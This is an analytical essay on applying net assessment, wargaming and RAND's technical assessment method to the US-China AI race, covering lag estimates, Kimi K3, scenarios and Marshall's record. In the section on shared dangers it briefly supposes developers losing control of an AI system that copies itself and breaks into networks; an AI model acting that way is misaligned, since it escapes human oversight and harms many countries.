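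Scenarios let an assessor vary something that is uncertain and could decide the outcome, such as whether an ally joins a war, and work out what follows in each case. Scenarios set twenty to twenty-five years ahead suit weapons that take a decade to develop and then serve for several more decades. A scenario is not a forecast, so even an unlikely one may be worth studying if its consequences are bad enough. But planners with a fixed budget still need some idea of the odds, and Marshall recommended Bayesian methods, which revise the probability of a claim as evidence arrives.

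In a wargame, people make the rival's choices. A Blue team plays one's own side and a Red team plays the opponent. A control team describes the opening situation, decides the results of each move and plays everyone else, including allies. The Blue and Red teams usually move without seeing each other's plans. The control team then reports what happened and advances the clock. In a game about long-term competition, a move may be a whole budget instead of an attack.

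Marshall thought such planning games would direct attention to the constraints on both sides and to how their forces developed together. Andre, reviewing the Pentagon's later work on competitive strategies, ranked the games among the four most promising tools, along with assessments of military balances, studies of particular military contingencies, and attempts to judge problems as Soviet analysts would. The last of these addresses a weakness of the games, because Americans playing Red are prone to mirror-imaging, or assuming that the adversary thinks as they do. Games also depend on the control team's judgement, and a few sessions cannot provide reliable probabilities.

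### Measuring a lag in months

Most of the equipment used to train and run AI models has a shorter life than a warship. If a country's stock of computing power doubles every year, the chips it owns today will make up only an eighth of the total in three years, even if they all still work. Analysts therefore usually measure the AI gap between the United States and China in months.

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two versions of this lag. The backward-looking lag is the time since the leader had the ability that the follower has now. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. The backward-looking one is a measurement, though an imprecise one, and the forward-looking one is a forecast.

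Both require a common scale. Epoch AI provides one in its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The method behind it, item response theory, treats the chance that a model solves a problem as depending on the model's ability and the problem's difficulty. In a common form,

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty has an even chance. Analysts estimate all the values together, so a hard test can count for more than an easy one without anyone choosing the weights by hand.

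Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2025), judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time. Kimi scored 145.1 on the index. According to Epoch AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 144.6 at the end of March and OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.1 in mid-April. Kimi was therefore between 6.7 and 7.2 months behind.

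The result depends heavily on the date. In July 2025 Alibaba released a Qwen3 model that scored 145.3, and the same calculation puts it only 3.3 to 3.8 months behind. The Chinese score then barely moved for three months, so the lag grew by one day each day. A lag measured just after a strong Chinese release will nearly always look short. The scores are also uncertain. The interval for Kimi K2 Thinking runs from 142.8 to 147.0, a width equal to about 3.6 months of progress at the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured at the frontier since September 2024.

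An average is a safer measure of the gap between US and Chinese models than a single comparison. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models were an average of seven months behind US models from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen months. CAISI (2026), using its own tests, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in April 2026.

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 cast doubt on these estimates. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one set of tests on building web pages. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up at the frontier (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*).

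The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. Moonshot published results on 35 tests, and Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them. They included no tests of cyber operations and little serious mathematics. scaling01 calculates a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the popular Artificial Analysis index, which puts 58 per cent of its weight on agents and short programming tasks. On Epoch AI's index, the lag is 4.4 to 5.3 months. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was behind an American model that was seven months old.

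Kimi K3 was weaker at cyber operations than at web design, and cyber operations matter more to a military balance. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government evaluation, found it significantly below the latest frontier models. According to The Decoder, Britain's AISI had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

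| Period | Comparison | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to end of 2025 | Chinese and US models, Epoch AI's index | 7 on average (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Start of 2025 | Open models and the frontier | 6 to 10 | The Decoder |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, US government tests | About 8 | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 | scaling01 |
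| November 2026 | Chinese models, warning of a possible lag | Up to 9 | Ahmed |

Chinese models' lag on broad tests seems to have narrowed from around seven or eight months to around five by July 2026, and it may have grown since. The lag could be larger than public releases suggest, because some models are used privately first. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview in February 2026, and the company gave it only to selected partners in April. Assuming recent trends continue, scaling01 estimates that Chinese models will match Mythos Preview around March 2027, eleven months after that limited release, with a range of about nine to fourteen months.

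The gap looks very different when measured in percentages. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)). But the Stanford AI Index had already put it at 2.7 per cent in April, according to Caixin Global (2026). In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, put the gap at around 3 per cent and called it the lowest on record.

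The percentage-point gap between two models' scores depends on how hard the test is. On CAISI's scale, a model that leads another by 200 points has three times the odds of solving a given task. If the weaker model solves half the tasks, its odds are 1 to 1, so the stronger model's are 3 to 1 and it solves 75 per cent. On an easier test where the weaker model solves 90 per cent, the odds are 9 to 1 and 27 to 1, and the stronger model solves about 96 per cent. The gap shrinks from 25 percentage points to about 6, although the difference in ability is the same.

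### What a lag is worth

The importance of a lag depends on how fast the leader is moving. If capability doubles every T months and the follower is L months behind, the leader is ahead by a ratio of

R = 2^(L/T).

With a doubling time of nine months, a six-month lag gives a ratio of about 1.6. If the doubling time falls to four and a half months, the same lag gives about 2.5.

| Lag | Ratio if capability doubles every 9 months | Ratio if it doubles every 4.5 months |
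|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 12 months | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 24 months | 6.3 | 40 |

When the leader's progress becomes twice as fast, the follower has to halve its lag to stay equally close. If the lag stays at six months while progress accelerates, the gap therefore widens. Even at a steady pace, the absolute difference grows. A leader at 100 and a follower at 63 are 37 units apart. One doubling later they are at 200 and 126, which is 74 units apart, although the lag and the ratio are the same.

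Researchers often measure AI progress in programming by the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. scaling01 estimates that this length doubles about every four months. If that rate applies to both countries, a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months means that the leading models can handle tasks 2.1 to 2.5 times as long. How much this advantage is worth depends on the use. A model that can work alone for eight hours instead of four may be little better at answering customers' questions, but it may be the first that can find and exploit a weakness in a computer network without help.

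Progress seems to have sped up. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. That implies progress of roughly 24 points a year, compared with the earlier trend of 14, although dividing one average by another gives only a rough estimate. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would have meant a lag of nearly seven months. So a follower's lag could fall from seven months to four even if the gap in points stayed the same. thezvi guessed in *On Kimi K3* that the model was about six months behind, and added that this was fewer months than before "but the months are denser now".

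This does not explain away all of the Chinese progress. At the end of 2025, the best American score on the index was about 9 points above the best Chinese scores. By July, after Kimi K3, the best publicly available American model led by about 4.5 points, though the margins of error overlap slightly.

### What could decide the outcome

Most scenarios for the AI competition reach only a few years ahead. Anthropic's *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, describes two. In one, the United States tightens its chip controls, obstructs distillation and speeds up its own adoption of AI. By 2028 American models are twelve to twenty-four months ahead, and China does not match that year's models until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the United States loosens its controls or leaves the gaps in them open. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains the advantage by adopting AI faster in its economy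 and armed forces and by selling cheap AI services abroad.

Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from much of what it recommends. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticises the company for unfounded confidence and unwillingness to consider contrary evidence.

The scenarios are also too few to support their conclusion. They change chip controls, distillation and adoption together, so they cannot show which matters most. They omit the cases where the United States tightens its controls and China still catches up, and where it loosens them and stays ahead. Anthropic cites one study estimating that the United States would have about eleven times as much compute as China's AI sector if controls tightened. But the ratio is already about seven by Epoch AI's figures, and Chinese models were only about five months behind in July. Raising the ratio from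 seven to eleven would not obviously lengthen the lag to one to two years. Anthropic has to rely on stopping distillation to explain the longer lag, and on its claim that compute produces better methods, which then speed up further research.

**Automated research.** If AI takes over improving AI, this claim becomes much stronger. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* forecasts when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. One forecaster moved the median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. A mid-year update moved the forecasts only slightly earlier, but the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November changed them sharply. All the forecasters then thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence was an estimate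 that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

Google DeepMind had reported the opposite about itself in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but overall progress had not sped up significantly, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. In late November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nonetheless called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

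These findings are less contradictory than they look. Suppose programming takes up 30 per cent of a research project and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 73 per cent of its former time, so research speeds up by a factor of less than 1.4. A company could automate nearly all its programming and see only a modest effect until AI also chose the experiments and interpreted the results. DeepMind's report is good evidence that this had not happened there by October, but weaker evidence about what to expect in 2027.

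An assessor can use Marshall's Bayesian approach to weigh DeepMind's finding. Suppose the assessor gives automated research in 2027 a 60 per cent chance, or odds of 3 to 2, and thinks the finding is two-thirds as likely if automation is coming that year as it is otherwise. Multiplying the odds by two-thirds makes them even, so the chance falls to 50 per cent. The assessor should plan for the November forecast, but it is too unstable to be the only case in the plan.

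A steady lag could hide a large change in the balance between the two countries. For example, a leader might be six months ahead when it automates its research and starts working five times as fast. Over the next six months it makes thirty months of progress at the old pace, while the follower makes six. The lead has grown from six months of old-pace work to thirty. But the backward-looking lag, which is the time since the leader was where the follower is now, is still six months, because the follower has just reached the point where the leader began to automate.

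In a **slow diffusion** scenario, businesses and governments take years to adopt AI, so a lead in models matters less. A crude measure of a country's position is its AI capability multiplied by the share of suitable work in which it uses AI. If the leader is 1.6 times as capable but uses AI in 20 per cent of that work, while the follower uses it in 40 per cent, the leader scores 32 and the follower 40. If the capability ratio rises to 2.5, the leader scores 50 and moves ahead. The follower's higher adoption can therefore outweigh the leader's better models when progress is slow, but not when it is fast.

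Anthropic accepts that faster adoption could outweigh having weaker models, but it expects armed forces to field new abilities "in weeks, not years". That is plausible for software that finds weaknesses in networks, but much less so for equipment that soldiers have to train with, maintain and trust. Buildings and habits change slowly in factories, hospitals and armies, so an assessor can still learn a good deal about them from trends over ten or twenty years.

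A blockade of Taiwan or a war over it could cut off most of the world's supply of the most advanced chips, leaving both countries much more dependent on the chips they already had. Suppose the United States starts with 72 units of compute and China with 10, in line with Epoch AI's shares, and that they add 10 and 3 units a year during the crisis. After three years they would have 102 and 19, and the American advantage would have fallen from about seven to one to a little over five to one.

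A crisis would also slow the growth of compute for both sides, which would probably lengthen the doubling time and make any given lag matter less. The United States would lose more of its expected growth because it buys far more of these chips. This might make Beijing less reluctant to risk a crisis if Chinese leaders feared that automated research was about to give Washington a decisive lead. A war would still do China vast harm in other ways, so chips alone are unlikely to determine their decision.

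### Wargames about AI and Taiwan

In *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) ran a wargame twenty-four times with varying assumptions about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. In most runs, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. Repeating the game showed which assumptions mattered, which a single session could not have done. The game covered the military campaign, so it provides little evidence about who would lead in AI afterwards.

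In the AI simulation game *Intelligence Rising*, players form teams that represent governments and AI companies, and facilitators decide the results of their choices. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. It reports that races between the teams were destabilising, and that teams often reached international agreements but struggled to keep them robust. Cybersecurity was critical, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

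These findings are useful mainly as warnings about what to examine. They come from facilitators' observations, not a controlled experiment, and the rules of the game influence how dangerous a race becomes. Players also know they are in a game and, unlike officials, have no real budgets or careers to protect.

Choosing the length of a turn is especially hard in any game about AI. If each turn represents a year and capability doubles every four months, models become eight times as capable between one decision and the next, and teams could not respond to most of the change. Three-month turns would let them respond, but a game covering twenty years would then need eighty turns.

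## How well net assessment has performed

Marshall's office made long-range judgements for four decades, and some are now old enough to check. Andrew Krepinevich and Barry Watts, who both worked for Marshall, credit him in their biography *The Last Warrior* with "an uncanny ability to peer into the long-term future". They base this claim mainly on three cases: his challenge to the CIA's estimates of Soviet military spending, his early attention to a "revolution in military affairs", and his prediction that China would become America's main rival. Michael Desch, a political scientist at Notre Dame, disputes all three in *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall* (The National Interest, 2014).

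### The burden of Soviet military spending

In the 1970s the Soviet Union published a defence budget of 17 or 18 billion rubles a year. Harrison (2003), in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?*, works out that this would have been no more than 2.8 per cent of gross national product (GNP) in 1980, and calls it a transparent lie. The CIA therefore made its own estimates of the burden, which is the share of a country's output that goes to its armed forces. In simple terms,

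b = (Q × p) / Y,

where Q is the quantity of military goods and services, p is their average price and Y is GNP. An analyst can get the burden wrong through any of the three, and each error has a different meaning. If Q is higher than expected, the rival has more weapons. If p is higher, it has the same weapons but pays more for them, and if Y is lower, its economy is weaker.

Until 1976 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union spent less than 8 per cent of its GNP on defence. Marshall thought this was too low. The CIA paper *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* describes one reason to doubt the estimate, which it calls the GNP paradox: the Soviet economy was about half the size of the American one and supported military programmes at least as large, yet the two countries seemed to spend about the same share of output on defence. If the United States spent 6 per cent, the Soviet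 figure should have been at least 12. Price differences could explain part of the gap, since Soviet conscripts, for example, earned very little.

In May 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet defence spending in the early 1970s to between 11 and 13 per cent of GNP. In *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, the former CIA economist James Noren attributes about 90 per cent of the increase in estimated spending to better information about ruble prices and costs, and very little to the discovery of larger programmes.

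Marshall was therefore right to doubt the old figure, but the correction was not evidence that the Soviet Union was stronger. A country that pays more than expected for the same forces is less efficient than it seemed, though its government may also be more determined. Politicians could easily mistake higher spending for greater strength. According to The Nation's *The Man From ONA*, a critical profile from Marshall's time as director, one of his office's first studies reported that the CIA was seriously underestimating Soviet military spending and power, and Schlesinger used it to get more money from Congress.

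Estimates of the Soviet military burden kept changing after 1976. The CIA's *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* found that the burden was almost constant from 1967 to 1977. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows* reported that by 1986 the CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) thought it had risen. Soviet leaders then revised their own figure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy*.

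| Who made the estimate | Period | Share of GNP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet government, published budget | 1980 | 2.8% at most | Harrison |
| CIA, before May 1976 | Early 1970s | Under 8% | Noren |
| CIA, May 1976 | 1970–75 | 11–13% | Noren |
| CIA, later assessment | 1967–77 | 11–12% or 12–13%, by definition used | CIA |
| CIA and DIA, 1986 | Early 1980s | 15–17% | Los Angeles Times |
| Soviet defence minister, March 1989 | Late 1980s | 3% | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
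| Mikhail Gorbachev, May 1989 | Late 1980s | 9% | Air & Space Forces Magazine |

The level of Soviet military spending remained uncertain after the Soviet Union ended. Harrison examined a document dated 1982 whose figures for 1976 to 1980 are much higher than any earlier estimate or official admission. The document looks authoritative, but it contains many puzzles, and he could not be certain that it was genuine.

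Marshall's admirers often put the Soviet military burden at about a quarter of GNP. To reach that figure from the CIA's 12.5 per cent, an analyst would have to double the estimate of spending, halve the estimate of GNP, or adjust both by less. For example, spending 40 per cent higher and GNP 30 per cent lower would give 25 per cent (12.5 × 1.4 / 0.7). That is possible, but Harrison's uncertain document is not enough to establish it.

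The CIA also did better on the Soviet economy than its critics suggest. Its analysts had noticed slowing growth by the early 1960s, and in 1979 they projected growth of only 2.5 per cent a year for 1981 to 1985. Its worst mistake was to keep reporting until 1982 that total military spending was rising by 4 to 5 per cent a year, although spending on new weapons had levelled off in the mid-1970s. *CIA estimates of Soviet military expenditure* (Becker, 1980) attributes much of the controversy over the estimates to Soviet secrecy, the CIA's reluctance to reveal its methods, and the effect of the results on American military budgets.

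Desch adds that Marshall consistently believed the Soviet Union used its strategic resources more efficiently than the United States did, which is hard to reconcile with a very heavy burden. Marshall also depended on the CIA, the agency he criticised. In a 1991 letter, he told a senior CIA official that the agency's cost estimates had been the main basis for his office's comparisons of military investment.

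Even a correct estimate of the military burden would not prove that the burden brought down the Soviet Union. Harrison points out that Gorbachev reduced military requirements in the late 1980s to leave more for investment and consumption, but the economy still began to collapse in 1990.

### The revolution in military affairs

In the 1970s Soviet military writers began to describe a "military-technical revolution" brought about by accurate long-range weapons, better sensors and computers. Marshall took them seriously. His office later preferred the phrase "revolution in military affairs", because it thought armed forces would also have to change how they were organised and how they fought. Krepinevich made this case in a 1992 assessment for the office.

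The assessment appeared a year after American guided bombs had impressed the world in the war against Iraq, so its prediction that such weapons would work deserves little credit. Its emphasis on organisation was more original. A net assessor is supposed to read what the rival's officers write and notice when they are right, so Marshall should not be criticised, as he sometimes is, for using an idea that came from the Soviets.

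Later wars supported part of the theory. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, most of the bombs its aircraft dropped were guided, and Iraq's army collapsed within weeks. The occupation that followed was a disaster. Desch thinks Marshall's faith in the revolution encouraged Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, in his enthusiasm for high-tech warfare. Krepinevich and Watts reply that Marshall had doubts about the plans for the war. Rumsfeld and the other planners bear most of the blame, but the theory was about destroying armies and was little help in governing a country afterwards.

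The theory was also difficult to test. In 1999, after studying the subject for almost twenty years, Marshall admitted that nobody had adequate models of information warfare or an analytic framework for judging its effects.

China's investment in precision missiles may not be independent confirmation of Marshall's theory, because Chinese planners may have learned from him. *Casting Net Assessment* (Schutte 2012) quotes General Chen Zhou, who led the writing of several Chinese defence white papers, as saying "Our great hero was Andy Marshall in the Pentagon". Chen said his colleagues had translated every word Marshall wrote. He may have been exaggerating to please a foreign interviewer. But if Chinese planners did learn from Marshall, the American assessment of the future would have helped China to bring it about.

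Desch sees China's strategy as the kind of asymmetric warfare that weaker powers have always used against stronger ones, and denies that it is an example of the mature revolution Marshall had in mind. The two descriptions are compatible, since a country can use precise missiles instead of building as many aircraft carriers as the United States.

### The early focus on China

CNAS makes the strongest claim about China. It says that in the 1990s, Marshall's analysts concluded that China intended to acquire the means to overturn the American-led order, while most people in Washington expected it to become a responsible member of the international community.

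One study from those years is public. Marshall asked Science Applications International Corporation, a defence contractor, to find better ways of assessing Asia over several decades, and the work began in 1990. *Asian Security Challenges* (Martin, 1994), the resulting study, confirms that Marshall turned to Asia early, but it is much less definite about China. Martin and his colleagues listed six problems for planners, beginning with the need for a more equal partnership with Japan. They wanted options both for a stronger, more assertive China and for one suffering prolonged instability at home. They wrote that nobody could predict the security conditions of the next century "with even rough accuracy".

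Preparing for both a strong China and a weak one was sensible advice, since planners could look for measures useful in both cases. But it is poor evidence of foresight, because such advice would probably seem wise whichever outcome occurred.

Other studies for the office made bolder claims. The Nation describes one from the mid-1990s which found that China would soon be able to defeat the United States in a regional war. A separate RAND study for the office put Chinese military spending at about $140 billion a year, more than twice other high estimates and seven or eight times the common low ones. The magazine objected that most Chinese soldiers had weapons a quarter of a century old and that the air force had no long-range bombers.

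The office correctly predicted the direction of change but expected it too early. In Cancian and his colleagues' wargames about Taiwan, set three decades after that study, China still lost most of the time. The Nation was right to doubt that the change would come "soon", but it also treated China as little more than a replacement for the Soviet threat, a view that has proved less accurate than the office's concern.

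How much the wrong date matters depends on what the reader is deciding. An early warning in 1995 could have helped an official planning research for the 2020s, but it might have led one buying equipment for immediate use to spend heavily on ships and aircraft that were obsolete before China became a serious opponent.

Desch also argues that plenty of strategists identified China as a rival without Marshall's help, and that Marshall's preoccupation with China and high-tech war led him to ignore terrorism before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Nation also mentions a 1991 report in which the office judged that North Korea's army could wipe out Seoul within ten days and that American forces could do little to stop it, though no war has tested that judgement.

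### Scoring a secret record

By Desch's count in 2014, Marshall's office had produced about twenty-five net assessments, of which only the one from 1992 had been declassified. Outsiders therefore know about the successes that former staff choose to describe and a few failures that critics have found. This makes it very hard to tell whether a good record reflects skill or luck. Suppose each of the twenty-five assessments contained four warnings, and that one long-range warning in ten comes true even when the analyst has no special skill. The office would then have about ten successes by chance, and a biography that described three of them could make its record look good.

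Secrecy also makes it hard to establish what Marshall said and when. A newspaper profile claimed that he had spotted the Soviet Union's environmental and demographic crises in 1977, but The Nation reported that his associates could not remember him saying so. Desch gives Marshall more credit, writing that he sponsored interviews with Soviet émigrés that revealed deep ethnic divisions and serious demographic problems in the Red Army. Schutte, who used long interviews with Marshall for his biographical study, warns that such oral history is subjective, and he relied on documents where he could.

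A flexible theory can also get credit for almost any outcome. Marshall had long explained Soviet weapons programmes mostly by internal causes, but Desch notes that in 1999 Marshall said that "every action creates a reaction". Either explanation can be right in a given case, but an assessor has to say in advance which one will apply.

Many of the people who vouch for the office have worked for it or received its money. Krepinevich and Watts were at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a think tank that reportedly got almost $3 million a year, or 40 per cent of its budget, from the office. Thomas Mahnken, who edited a 2020 book on net assessment, later led the same think tank. According to an admiring article in National Review, Marshall's disciples have populated virtually every defence-policy group in Washington. When Secretary of Defense William Cohen proposed lowering the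 office's status in 1997, a former Marshall aide who had become an executive at the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman helped lead the campaign that stopped him.

The praise may be right despite these connections, since the people who have seen secret work are usually best able to judge it. But ten favourable opinions from members of one circle are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. The critics have weaknesses too. The Nation, a left-wing magazine with a long history of opposing military spending, relied heavily on one unnamed former Pentagon official.

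Marshall's defenders often reply that prediction was never the purpose of net assessment. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Andy Marshall's Century* (2019) says Marshall considered predictions a dangerous foundation for national security. In *Measures of Power* (Foreign Affairs, 2019), Krepinevich sees the lasting value of net assessment in its approach to long, open-ended conflicts and to the basic measures of military power. Mahnken more modestly concludes that the office's influence "varied dramatically" and that some senior officials valued it for its analysis, ideas and ability to bring people together.

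Marshall was proudest of the network of scholars he had built, according to Strategic Study India's review of his biography, *The Last Warrior* (2015). Even Krepinevich and Watts concede that he did little to overcome other officials' mistrust, which reduced his influence.

The defence that Marshall's office asked good questions is convincing, but it is incompatible with the claim that the office could see into the future. On the public evidence, the office asked useful questions early: what Soviet forces cost the Soviet economy, how armies would have to reorganise around precise weapons, and what might happen in Asia. There is no good public evidence that its answers were more accurate than those of other competent analysts. To find out, someone would have to list the forecasts in the classified assessments and compare them with what the CIA and others were saying on the same dates. Desch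 called for a systematic review of this kind in 2014.

The case for using net assessment as a standard for studies of AI therefore has to rest on the method's reasoning. Examining both sides, their responses and their long-term trends makes sense whether or not Marshall's staff forecast well. An AI study doesn't deserve more confidence just because it follows a method with a famous history.

### Dangers that both sides share

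An office that exists to study rivals may come to overstate rivalry. In *推动美国国防战略调整的幕后之手*, a review of Marshall's biography, 张 (2018), a scholar at China's Academy of Military Sciences, recommends learning from net assessment but says that it is guided by ideology and exaggerates risks. As an officer of a rival army, 张 has an obvious interest in saying this, but American critics have said much the same.

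Marshall's writing partly supports the charge. In 1972 he called the strategic arms competition "for planning purposes, endless", but it ended within twenty years. He also thought arms controllers exaggerated their worries about strategic stability. Instability was the main danger both sides shared in the Cold War, since a crisis or a false alarm could have led to a nuclear war that neither government wanted.

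The difficulty is partly built into the idea of a net result. Let B be Blue's position and R be Red's, so that Blue's lead is B − R. If an accident costs each side L, the lead becomes

(B − L) − (R − L) = B − R.

A loss that both sides suffer equally disappears from the comparison, however large it is. Suppose Blue can improve its own position by 10 points by rushing out a new AI system, but rushing adds a 5 per cent chance of an accident in which each side loses 400 points. Blue's expected lead grows by 10 points, but its expected position worsens by 10, because the average loss from the accident is 20. An assessor who reports only the lead would make rushing look like a good decision.

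Accidents with advanced AI could be of this kind. If developers lose control of a system that can copy itself and break into computer networks, the damage would probably spread to other countries. Kissinger, who ordered the first national net assessment, argued shortly before his death in 2023 that the United States and China should work together to prevent an AI catastrophe. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

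Bracken, who defends net assessment, accepts that strategy is more than rivalry. The method leaves assessors free to consider shared dangers, as Martin and his colleagues did in 1994. Their six problems included maintaining inhibitions against using nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and helping Korea unify peacefully. But they had to add these deliberately, because a comparison of forces would not have revealed them.

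The size of one country's lead over the other can also affect how large a shared danger is. If American developers were five months ahead, they could spend three months testing a model before release and still be first. With a lead of one month they could not, and each side might cut its testing because it expected the other to do the same. A longer lead does not guarantee more caution, since American companies also race each other. If the two governments could check each other's testing, they would have less need of a lead.

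## RAND's method for assessing one technology

Marshall's office worked mostly in secret, but RAND has published a narrower version of net assessment with the steps written down. *Net Technical Assessment* (Schmid, Ohlandt and Cochran, 2024) explains how to judge the competition between the United States and its rivals in one area of technology, such as hypersonic missiles or quantum science.

The Pentagon's research and engineering office asked RAND for the method and wanted results quickly enough to influence its yearly budget. RAND and five other research organisations carried out 17 assessments in 18 months, covering 14 technology areas that the Pentagon considered critical. One assessment was on AI and another on autonomous systems. The published report gives no results from either, and illustrates the method with a finding about quantum communications. The Pentagon's budget request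 for 2026 still included such assessments, according to HigherGov's *Analytic Assessments*. They share a $41 million budget line with other work.

A traditional net assessor starts with a military contest and asks which technologies might matter in it. RAND starts with a technology that both countries already consider important and asks what it could do in several military situations. The analyst doesn't have to forecast every technology at once, but rival solutions are hard to compare. Some participants in the workshop on hypersonic missiles wanted to discuss slower missiles too, because they can do many of the same jobs. Analysts who leave out the slower missiles could overrate the hypersonic ones.

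The method has three tasks. In the first, researchers describe the state of the art and measure each country's standing. In the second, workshop participants find and judge military uses. The third is a review by intelligence officials.

### Describing the state of the art

A team of technical experts, mostly with doctorates in the field, divides the area into three to twelve technologies. They choose ones that could work within twenty years and would have a large military effect. For each technology, they judge how mature its main components are, how fast those components are improving and what is holding them back. The team presents the results in a report and a briefing, so that the officers and strategists at the later workshop start with the same basic knowledge as the engineers.

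Schmid and colleagues recognise that the experts might leave out something important. Where possible, they had the Pentagon official in charge of the area check the list, and they let workshop participants suggest additions. These checks can catch an oversight, but they are less likely to catch a technology that few people in the field take seriously yet.

### Measuring each country's standing

RAND measures national standing with four figures from databases of patents and scientific papers. An expert first picks search terms that bring up few irrelevant results. "Quantum", for example, is too broad for a search about quantum encryption.

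The first figure is the number of a country's papers among the most cited tenth in the field that year. The second is its number of patents, adjusted for quality:

adjusted patents = P × f/F,

where P is the number of patents, f is the average number of countries in which the country's inventors file each patent, and F is the world average. The third adds the number of organisations that publish papers to the number that hold patents. The fourth, network density, is meant to show how closely organisations work together. It divides the number of collaborations between organisations by the number of possible pairs.

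Jon Schmid had already tried these measures on AI and machine learning in 2017 and 2018, in *An Open-Source Method for Assessing National Scientific and Technological Standing*.

| Measure, 2017–2018 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Highly cited papers | 2,005 | 1,033 |
| Patents before adjustment | 3,442 | 18,646 |
| Patents after adjustment | 5,091 | 14,875 |
| Organisations publishing or patenting | 5,543 | 4,726 |
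| Network density | 0.027% | 0.017% |

The United States came first among nine countries on every measure except patents, and Schmid thought there was a strong case that it led the field. He refused to combine the four measures into one score, partly because a high total for China would have hidden its lower network density. The results are now out of date because they predate the rise of large language models.

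Network density favours countries that produce a lot of research, which weakens it as a measure. In Schmid's results, the densities are almost exactly proportional to each country's total number of collaborations, so he seems to have divided every total by the same number. The United States ranks above China on density, but China had more collaborations per paper, at about 16 to the United States' 13. Russia had about 126 per paper, probably because a few of its papers had very many contributors, and a single paper by 200 organisations creates 19,900 pairs of organisations.

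The patent adjustment has a different problem. Filing abroad is expensive, so inventors tend to do it for their more valuable patents. Adjusting for this cuts China's lead from 5.4:1 to 2.9:1. But a company that sells only at home, or works for its own country's army, has little reason to file abroad, however good its inventions are.

Schmid warns that public records miss secret work and that the method ignores technology a country buys or steals. RAND (2024) points out that signs of a rival's interests can have "a poor signal-to-noise ratio" during basic and applied research. The measures may therefore reveal least at these stages, when a warning would be most useful.

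### Finding and judging military uses

The second task is a one-day workshop with engineers, military officers, strategists and regional experts. RAND presents three situations: ordinary competition between great powers, hostile acts against an American partner that stop short of war, and major combat. It chooses these situations for their importance to American strategy rather than their fit with the technology. Participants then propose uses for the technology, explain how each would work and what problem it would solve, and score each use from 0 to 5 on two scales.

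| Score | Military advantage | Time until forces could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Never, physically impossible |
| 1 | Limited, no direct effect | Unlikely within 20 years |
| 2 | Convenient | 10–20 years |
| 3 | Beneficial | 5–10 years |
| 4 | Essential to operations | Within the Pentagon's current multi-year spending plan |
| 5 | Changes how the US military operates | 1–2 years |

The average score for a use can hide disagreement. It is 3 if five people all give a score of 3, but also if three give 5 and two give 0. RAND therefore records the spread of votes, asks people to explain the widest disagreements and holds a second vote. This helps separate real disputes from misunderstandings. Schmid and colleagues still don't treat the findings of a single day as definitive.

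Both scales rate uses from the American point of view. Neither shows how much a use would help China or when Chinese forces could have it, so a technology that helped China more than the United States could still get top marks. RAND ends the day by asking participants which technologies favour Red over Blue, but they discuss this without voting.

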